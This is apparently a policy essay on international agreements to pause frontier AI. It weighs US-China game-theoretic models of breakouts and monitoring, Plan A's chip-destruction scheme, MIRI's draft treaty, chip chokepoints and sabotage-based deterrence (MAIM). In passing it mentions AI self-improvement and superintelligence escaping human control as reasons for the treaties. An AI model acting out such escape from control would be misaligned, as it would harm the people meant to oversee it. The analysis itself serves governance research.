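During the pause, companies keep installing chips to serve customers and do safety research. The model assumes computing power doubles every six months. Quadrupling it only doubles the speed of research, so potential research speed doubles every year. A follower that has obeyed the rules for a year is still just as far behind, but if it then cheats, its research runs twice as fast as it would have on the first day of the pause. It catches up sooner, and the leader has less time to respond.

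| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed to deter a breakout | Payoff after paying for it | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

The time inspectors have to detect a secret programme falls to 6.9 months by month 18.9 of the pause. Inspectors could still deter a breakout after that, but both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections. A fixed standard for detection also becomes too slow as the pause continues. Finding a secret programme ten months after it began would be soon enough if it began at the start of the pause, but too late if it began in month 12.

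Negotiators could move the date in several ways, such as requiring both countries to do the same amount of safety research and verifying that they do it. In the simulation, this cuts the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month mutual pause by 32 percent. The same cut would lower the 10 percent risk assumed in the payoffs to 6.8 percent and raise C from 2.5 to 2.6. A breakout would then be less tempting, and each country would give up more to prevent one, so the agreement could work with a shorter window.

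| Terms of the agreement | Shortest workable window (months) | Last month in which both prefer to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6.9 | 18.9 |
| Victim needs one month to restart | 7.9 | 14.8 |
| Victim needs two months to restart | 8.9 | 10.9 |
| Matched safety research | 5.4 | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.8 | Never |

If monitoring costs half as much, the model stops at month 31.8 for a different reason. By then, the follower could no longer catch up before the proposed 36-month pause is due to end.

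### Which results depend on assumptions?

Gan's dates rest on illustrative figures for the risks, costs and price of monitoring, and for the values placed on survival and control. A more general and robust finding is that the window for a voluntary pause shrinks if computing power keeps growing and the other inputs stay fixed. This happened in every variation that began with a window.

These dates depend heavily on the baseline's assumptions. It assumes that each country would win half of the strategic control in an open race. If the leader would win 55 percent, the follower has less to gain from cooperating, and the last workable date falls to month 10.8. At 60 percent, it falls to month 2.9. The baseline also gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader. If that window shrinks instead, the last workable date could fall to month 12.4.

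The payoffs are based on a lower risk of catastrophe in a race than the simulation uses. With the simulation's 80 percent risk, the victim of a breakout would rather wait than restart, as in the game of Chicken described earlier. The threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and the agreement then works only until month 10.4. If the risk is 28 percent, cooperation is worth so little that the agreement fails almost at once. Both cases give less time than the baseline of 18.9 months, so the baseline is not a cautious estimate.

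Rivals that are closer in capability can also sustain a pause for less time. At the start of the pause, a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would need 4.4 months to catch up. These two rivals could not begin an agreement at the baseline cost of monitoring, though they could at half that cost. This matters for Plan A because publishing every algorithm for five years would bring China closer to the frontier before the 2035 pause began. Plan A's pause is also meant to last 60 months, much longer than any time in the table. But the model's results don't apply directly to Plan A, because the leader in the model stops when AI can automate machine learning engineering, whereas Plan A stops at about the level where the model ends.

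The AI Futures Project considers cheating far less dangerous. Alexander reports that, by its calculation, a country that had hidden 1.5 percent of its computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The two estimates define success differently. In Gan's model, a breakout succeeds when the follower passes the leader's frozen level, while in Plan A, a secret project has to reach the point where AI rapidly improves itself. Even in Gan's model, if the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited the full 36 months before restarting, the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. So the short window matters only if a government could do something decisive with a temporary lead, such as disabling its rival's forces.

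The model omits false alarms and includes only the financial cost of monitoring. An agreement would be harder if inspections exposed secrets, the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. Repeated renewal could make it easier, because each country would have future cooperation to lose.

### How should a pause end?

Most proposals for a pause describe the limits in more detail than when to lift them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers how NATO members and China might end a cap on the computing power used to train a model. None of the earlier treaties it surveys, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, names a condition under which the whole treaty would end. Their exit terms mostly cover individual countries that want to leave early.

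An agreement with no exit could encourage cheating, even though it might look stronger. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party to a treaty without a withdrawal clause can usually leave only if all the others consent. Governments may change their minds about AI faster than about most subjects, and one that feels trapped is more likely to cheat. In Finke's scenario, the main penalty for cheating is a damaged reputation, so it would not take much to make a government cheat.

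A fixed end date is easy to check and has plenty of precedent. But companies that expect the limits to lapse can spend the last months preparing to race, and opponents of the limits know when to lobby. The parties could instead lift the limits when AI becomes safe enough to develop. A council of experts could decide when that is, but governments may disagree with it. Or the parties could list technical problems that researchers must solve first, but companies would work to satisfy the wording of the list whether or not the danger had passed. Finke recommends combining a fixed term with conditions. The limits would run for a fixed period, after which an organisation founded at the start of that period would specify the conditions for relaxing them. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

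In the repeated game, a known last round gave both countries a reason to cheat, but Gan's model suggests that an end date can also protect the leader. If the leader is due to restart before a follower could catch up, the follower can't win by cheating, even if inspectors find nothing. A pause of just under 12 months would be short enough. If the parties renewed it, the next term would have to be under about 8.6 months and the one after that under about 6.5, because the follower would need less and less time to catch up. Each renewal would also need a thorough search for hidden programmes, since a leader that renewed without knowing of one would lose this protection. Short terms would not protect the follower from a leader that cheated.

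The notice period for withdrawal involves a similar trade-off. Finke suggests four months, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that members could leave in time to stay ahead if a country outside the agreement began to build one. About 72 percent of the 86 agreements in an earlier study had longer notice periods, and members worried mainly about each other might prefer more warning. Still, a country that gives notice tells its rivals what inspectors might otherwise have taken years to find out.

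### Destroying the chips if the deal fails

Plan A proposes a more drastic way to handle a country's exit. Each country would build its new data centres where its rival could easily seize them, with China's in Canada and the United States' in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, the United States would move to seize the Chinese sites, and China would destroy its own chips before the United States could take them. The reverse would happen in Mongolia. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

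The arrangement is meant to solve the problem of the shrinking window by making a country that broke the deal lose the chips it had accumulated. But this threat is coercive by the definition used here, even though both sides would have accepted it in advance, because a country that lost most of its chips would probably be worse off than if it had never signed.

The arrangement might also be unstable. Friedman notes that nuclear forces can survive a first strike and retaliate, whereas these data centres would be exposed and valuable, so a false alarm could lead to seizure or sabotage. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that radar can detect a missile launch, but no comparable instrument can detect when an AI project has become dangerous. A government might also trigger the destruction for unrelated reasons if its economy depended less on AI than its rival's.

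If the pause collapsed and the destruction failed, both sides would have vast computing power ready for a race. Tom Davidson calls this "dry tinder". *Additional research for Plan A* accepts that a version of the plan could avoid the problem by limiting mainly chips rather than algorithms. In Gan's model, the follower's window would then stop shrinking, because it shrinks only as computing power grows.

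In a comment under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader proposed also dismantling the chip factories and the machines that equip them. The reader thought it would then take 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train new frontier models, which would leave time to revive a failed deal. One of the plan's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that it would make cheating more rewarding. A secret project with 100,000 chips could be decisive if nobody else has any, but it is a minor threat when the declared data centres hold hundreds of millions.

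### Would Washington and Beijing sign?

Plan A's authors individually give it a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, according to Friedman, whose main objection is that the two governments want incompatible things. Access to American algorithms and time to catch up would attract China, but those are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Even if verification showed that both sides were keeping their promises, a government could still find the division of the gains unacceptable.

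Gan's model does not resolve this serious objection, because it assumes that both countries prefer a pause that freezes the gap between them to racing. According to the plan, anyone worried about losing control of AI, or about a few people gaining too much power through it, should prefer the deal, except the people who would gain that power, and the leading AI companies will probably oppose it for that reason.

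China might not want a deal either. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months but notes that China leads in batteries, electricity, robots and much else, so its leaders may not believe they are about to lose. One of Plan A's authors conceded that this would weaken China's reasons to sign, but replied that the American government would have more reason to sign if it saw its lead disappearing. That reply is strongest if China is overtaking the United States. If each government is confident of winning, neither has much reason to sign. A commenter on the announcement objected that the plan treats China as a single actor. A deal could enrich ordinary citizens while reducing the power of the leaders who would have to approve it.

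According to the same critique, Plan A explains at length how each country would monitor the other and how it could destroy the other's chips, but includes no procedure for settling disputes that fall short of that. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning after their release. American regulators want a ban and Chinese regulators don't, so the president phones Xi and they threaten each other until they reach a bargain. The critic doubts that either government would give a rival such power over its economy on those terms. The author who replied said the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better idea, but thought that letting governments "muddle through" with full information was still better than the present situation. Even if it is, that doesn't show that governments would accept the plan.

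The plan also faces practical obstacles. Inspecting data centres could let governments read what people ask their AI systems. The author replied that the plan would still work if far more AI use were private. Friedman points out that the scenario has essential verification tools running worldwide in about three years, although the project's own assessment lists some of them as not started or behind schedule. An American president would also need the cooperation of Congress, the courts and private companies.

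Friedman would start with narrower steps, such as limited inspections of civilian data centres, concessions either side can reverse, and relief from export controls in return for compliance. The two governments could begin some of these within their existing dialogue. But in Gan's model, if China gains computing power faster than the United States in the meantime, a later pause would begin with a shorter response window.

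## Can an AI agreement cope with states outside it without using force?

If the United States and China paused together and both kept their word, other countries could still carry on. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence, has drafted an agreement that tries to deal with them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI's governance team (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together but did nothing about the others, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

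### How outsiders can undo an agreement

A state outside the agreement could undermine it most directly by building a more powerful AI system, but MIRI also describes several indirect ways. A company in a member country could move a banned project to an unmonitored data centre abroad, perhaps with its own government's help. Researchers could also emigrate to continue work that the agreement bans at home. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical, so the loss of a few dozen could make a significant difference.

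New algorithms developed outside the agreement would let anyone, including a cheat inside it, train a dangerous model with less hardware. Companies that don't pay for inspections or safety tests can undercut those that do, and the companies that lose business will press their governments to leave the agreement or never join. Members also have to monitor every country that stays out. MIRI expects this expense to deter small countries most, particularly at the start, when there are many outsiders to monitor and few members to share the cost.

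These problems shrink as countries join. Each new member removes a place to hide a laboratory and a source of cheap competition, which could lead more countries to join, as happened under the Montreal Protocol. The risk of a catastrophe may not shrink in the same way, because it depends on which countries join as well as how many. Suppose ten countries outside an agreement are developing frontier AI. Nine are careful, and each has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The tenth is reckless and has a 20 percent chance. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 27 percent. If all nine careful countries join and stop development, it falls only to 20 percent, but if the reckless one alone does so, it falls to about 9 percent. The most reckless government is also likely to be the hardest to recruit.

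### What the chip supply chain lets a coalition withhold

A reckless government can't do much with AI unless it has chips. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) describes AI as needing algorithms, data and computing power. Algorithms and data are easy to copy or steal, but the supply of computing power has several chokepoints.

MIRI argues that if China joined the United States and its allies in a coalition, no outside country could realistically make chips as good as the coalition's. American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them in a couple of plants. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to etch the smallest transistors. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory to feed data to the processor quickly, and SK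 Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate that market. MIRI's claim seems right for at least several years, since China itself has struggled to copy each step.

An outsider would still have the chips it had already bought. MIRI expects these to wear out and become obsolete, but better algorithms would let the remaining chips do more. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. Suppose an outsider loses a fifth of its chips every year and can't replace them. After three years it has about half of them left, but training a model as capable as today's best takes one twenty-seventh of the computing. The remaining chips could therefore train such a model about 14 times as fast as the full stock could today.

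The supply chain gives a coalition less power over China. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reports that Chinese chips now make up more than half of the country's AI chip market. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that they have also begun to power training runs. China's total output is still far behind. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, calculate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* suggests an even wider gap. It estimates that Huawei would not reach half of Nvidia's output by 2027 even if it increased its own a hundredfold.

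The gap is unlikely to close soon. Epoch AI, a research group, projects that Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory will fall from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, but that its lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly three times to nine. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply in 2028, it would have about as much memory as Nvidia but would still produce only 11 percent as much computing power.

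But China would not have to match Nvidia to break a strict limit. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that one data centre in Inner Mongolia, running on Huawei chips, has as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is about 5,000 times the threshold in MIRI's draft, which would require inspectors to monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. So although Washington's chip controls can keep China behind in a race, they can't hold it to a low limit that Beijing rejects. Together, the two countries could use chip controls to hold almost any other country to such a limit.

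Falling computing needs would eventually weaken their control too. The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and leaves those below 10²² unmonitored. If needs keep falling threefold a year, in a little over four years a run too small to monitor could match what a run at the upper limit can do today. A breakthrough could shorten that time. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut computing needs by an estimated factor of 7.2 on its own. The draft therefore also bans some research, but outsiders have not agreed to that ban.

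### What members could gain

A coalition can also use its control of chips to reward members. Under the draft, a country may keep running AI chips as long as inspectors can confirm that it isn't using them for banned work. MIRI also proposes giving members access to shared computing clusters for socially useful work, and giving poorer members technical help and money to help pay for monitoring.

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues proposed using market access as a reward. An international body would certify countries whose regulators met a common standard. Members would refuse to import goods or services that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell them chips. Because only countries could be certified, companies would have a reason to ask their governments to adopt the standard. The incentive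 would be strong for a country that exports a lot to members, but weak for one that can rely on its home market.

Governments might care more about their share of the wealth AI could create. In AI Prospects' *Coercive Cooperation*, the researcher Eric Drexler assigns illustrative payoffs of 95 to each of two powers that cooperate, 100 to a power that achieves domination and −100 to the loser. Domination adds little because Drexler expects advanced AI to make both sides rich if they cooperate. With these payoffs, a government should gamble on domination only if its chance of winning is above 97.5 percent. If its share of the gains from cooperation were worth only 40, that threshold would fall to 70 percent. A coalition that wants to rely on incentives therefore has reason to be generous to its weaker members. Drexler concedes that the figures leave out the satisfaction of defeating an enemy.

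Rewards can also spread the capability that the agreement is meant to contain, as civilian nuclear help sometimes did. The danger depends on whether the coalition can take the reward back:

| Benefit | What members can do after a breach | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Time on a shared cluster | Cut off access at once | The user hides dangerous work among permitted tasks |
| Chips installed in the member's own country | Stop supplying more, or disable them if they contain a lock | The member uses them for a breakout |
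| Access to markets | Close them again | Earnings pay for a secret programme |
| Money | Stop future payments | The same |
| Model weights or training methods | Nothing | Permanent loss of control |

Large chip sales would be a powerful inducement for China. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. The Council gives this as a reason not to sell them. It is a good reason if the chips lack reliable locks, because China could keep using them after breaking its promises. Time on a shared cluster is safer for the coalition because others can cut off a rival's access, but the rival will value it less for the same reason.

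Engineers can make some rewards safer. With the algorithms of 2025, training a model required much faster connections between chips than running a finished one. According to Scher and colleagues, a coalition could therefore supply chips joined by slow cables. These chips could serve customers but not train a large model. This would not stop a member from using an existing model for dangerous research, which is much harder for inspectors to detect than training. The longer countries wait to make an agreement, the more dangerous their existing models will be.

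### From sanctions to destroying hardware

MIRI's draft backs up its rewards with force. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, which other powerful states could join later. A country that received a complaint would have five days to explain itself, and might have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's request. But the council would decide on these inspections by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block one on its own territory. The other country would then have to rely on its intelligence agencies and on routine monitoring of declared sites.

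If there is credible evidence that a country is trying to build superintelligence, members would normally begin with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, or there was no time for them, a member could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize chips, or disable hardware by military force. It would have to say publicly what it was attacking and under what conditions it would stop, and it could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The draft invokes the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but many international lawyers reject that argument when the country being targeted is not about to attack.

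These measures apply to countries that never signed and to countries that leave. A member must give 12 months' notice before withdrawing and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal terms they found in earlier treaties. This requirement is coercion by the definition used here, because a country that leaves ends up worse off than if it had never joined.

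Scher and colleagues included force in their treaty to deal with governments that don't share their fears about superintelligence. A leader who believes it will be safe may think its benefits outweigh anything a coalition can offer. Most treaties leave the threat of force implied, but they state it openly because they think this makes the threat more effective and allows the treaty to limit the use of force.

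Whether a coalition would carry out a threat of force depends on the target. It could destroy a data centre in a small country with little risk to itself, but it could probably also stop that country by refusing to sell it chips. Force would matter most against a nuclear power that makes its own chips, which would also be the most dangerous target to attack.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

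In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) start with the threat of sabotage and turn to a treaty later. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect a great power to sabotage a rival's AI project before the project can produce overwhelming superiority. They call the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

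Hendrycks and colleagues argue that without a threat of force, states will break their treaties. In the stand-off they describe, a state would first spy on its rival's AI projects. If it saw a dangerous one, it could sabotage it covertly, then launch open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, fire missiles at data centres. The main trigger would be what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. To keep the stand-off stable, states would tell each other in advance what they would not tolerate and how they would escalate. They would also agree on inspections and avoid protecting their projects so well that a rival panicked.

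Political scientists at RAND, an American research organisation, called the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that seeking total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage is self-defence. Sabotage might be justified as self-defence, but it would still be coercion as defined here. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right that rivals would sabotage each other anyway, both sides would benefit from an agreement to stop. The prospect of such an agreement would also give a government a reason to begin sabotage early and then offer to end it in exchange for concessions.

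In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates the likelihood of the stand-off in three steps, assuming the United States leads in AI. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he sees a 60 percent chance that China would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60 percent chance that Washington would back down. Multiplied together, these put the chance of the stand-off at about 25 percent. The figures are one researcher's judgement, but they suggest that planners should not assume the stand-off will arise by itself.

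### Does the prospect of a decisive win defeat incentives?

People who think threats are necessary argue that a government about to win everything has no reason to care about losing its market access or its share of a computing pool. They are right about this, but the prospect of a decisive win also makes threats less effective.

Rehman and his co-authors at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, noticed that a country that halts its programme to avoid sabotage loses the programme anyway. It might as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails. Suppose a programme is worth 10 to a country if it succeeds, stopping is worth 0, and sabotage leaves the country with nothing and a repair bill of 1. The country will stop only if sabotage is at least 91 percent likely to succeed. If other countries offer it a reward for stopping, the sabotage doesn't have to be as reliable:

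| Reward for stopping | Success rate needed if the programme is worth 10 | Success rate needed if the programme is worth 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 99% |
| 2 | 73% | 97% |
| 5 | 45% | 94% |
| 10 | 0% | 89% |

If the programme is worth 10 to the country, rewards and threats can substitute for each other, and a large enough reward works without any threat. If it is worth 100, even the largest reward in the table does little, and sabotage has to succeed almost every time to deter the country. A less reliable threat could deter it if the threatened damage were far greater. If the country expected a war with losses of 100 to follow a failed attempt, a 50 percent chance of that outcome would be enough, even with no reward. But the war would also hurt the country making the threat, so the country being threatened might not believe it.

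The dispute is mainly about whether anyone expects a prize that large. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a country would gain world domination by reaching superintelligence first. China has recently been only months behind the United States, it could probably steal American models, and nuclear weapons might still deter a country with much better AI. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a lead of a few months could become enormous once AI systems do the research themselves. Nobody has evidence from such a period. A coalition also has to deal with governments that wrongly expect to win, because they can do as much harm as those that are right.

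*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a related reason why fear alone may not restrain a racer. In a nuclear stand-off, a country strikes first only if victory is worth at least V*:

V* = [I + (1 − π)D]/π

Here I is the cost of acting, π is the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons, and D is the damage if it fails. With I = 1, π = 0.1 and D = 100, victory has to be worth 910 to justify a strike. Doubling D almost exactly doubles that threshold. But in the model's AI race, D has no effect on the decision, because a country that waits is just as exposed to a catastrophe caused by its rival.

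An agreement would change this result if it stopped the rival, because waiting would then make a catastrophe less likely. Supporters of sabotage could argue that their threat would do the same. Neither method solves the problem of a government that doesn't believe in the catastrophe.

### Do threats make the problem worse?

A country that fears sabotage has good reason to hide its data centres or bury them. Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States could respond to Chinese threats by hardening its projects, concealing its progress and promising massive retaliation. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals' progress is already harder to observe than supporters of deterrence acknowledge. Secrecy would make sabotage less reliable and would also undermine inspections.

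Attacks on nuclear programmes have had mixed results. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 led Saddam Hussein to start a determined secret weapons programme. But Syria never rebuilt the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. The strikes on Iran destroyed enrichment plants but left inspectors unable to trace the country's uranium. Large data centres are harder to hide than a laboratory. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that they give off too much heat to be easily built underground, and that hardening them would take time that a developer could spend on research.

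Threats could also lead to war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. AI development advances gradually, so a rival may not know when it has gone too far or when to believe a warning. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn that if companies learn to resist cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles will be left.

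Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research. They find it easier to imagine if the rival's AI is visibly improving itself very fast, since the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They also think a race would make a crisis over Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips, more likely to end in war. Even Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals. They reply that an AI race brings these dangers with or without their proposal, and that clear warnings would reduce them. This is plausible for rivals that already intend to sabotage each other, but a public threat could also persuade a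 government that had never considered sabotage to prepare for it.

It is less clear that threats would keep countries from joining an agreement. Under MIRI's draft, staying outside gives no protection from attack. But joining is also risky, because a member has to gather its chips in declared sites, where a rival could find and destroy them, and can't take them if it leaves. A government that trusted the coalition's promises but not its targeting might reasonably prefer to stay out. Removing the exit terms would make joining more attractive, but would also let a member build up its computing power and then leave.

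Drexler suggests putting pressure on a rival without threatening it. He borrows Schelling's distinction between threatening a punishment that would also harm the side imposing it and warning of what will happen anyway. A government can tell its rival that a race would endanger both, and that it will build up its own defences if the rival refuses to cooperate. The rival may find this more believable and less provocative than a threat to bomb its data centres.

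### Coercion without force

Export controls can be coercive even though they involve no force. If the United States and China agreed to stop selling chips to a country in the Persian Gulf that buys them freely today, that would be coercion unless the country gained more in safety than it lost in chips. China already faces American controls, so an offer to lift some of them could be an incentive.

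If a coalition distrusts a government too much to sell it chips under any conditions, it can use chip controls to stop that government, but not to persuade it to join. MIRI's plan mostly avoids this problem by keeping the members' own chips under supervision.

### What would make incentives enough?

Incentives and chip controls could suffice without force only if every country able to build its own advanced chips joined the agreement. In practice that means China as well as the United States and its allies. A coalition without China could slow China down, but China already has enough hardware to exceed the limits in MIRI's draft. Each member would also have to value the agreement more than its chance of winning a race, which is easier if leaders think rivals would stay close behind them or superintelligence might escape everyone's control.

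The members would then have to keep that chance small by finding secret projects early and by stopping chip sales before better algorithms made the chips unnecessary. If a project went ahead anyway, they could threaten to resume their own development. This might deter a government that hoped to win alone, but not one that saw no danger in a race. Carrying out the threat would also add to the risk that the agreement was supposed to reduce.

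Historical precedent is stronger for restraining outsiders than for restraining the leading powers. Emery-Xu and colleagues find strong precedent for only one kind of multilateral control over powerful military technology, which combines an agreement to stop its spread with norms about its use. They find no clear case in which major powers gave up developing such a technology without a ready substitute. They also discuss giving a single international body control of the most advanced AI, which would need less intrusive monitoring but would require countries to give up some sovereignty.

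An agreement based on incentives would be most likely to work for a few years, while advanced chips remain hard to make and training still takes many of them. During that time, most countries outside the agreement would be unable to build frontier AI quickly, even if their leaders wanted to. If computing needs kept falling, a reckless government or company could eventually build it with hardware it already had. The members would then have to persuade it to stop, use force or accept the risk.
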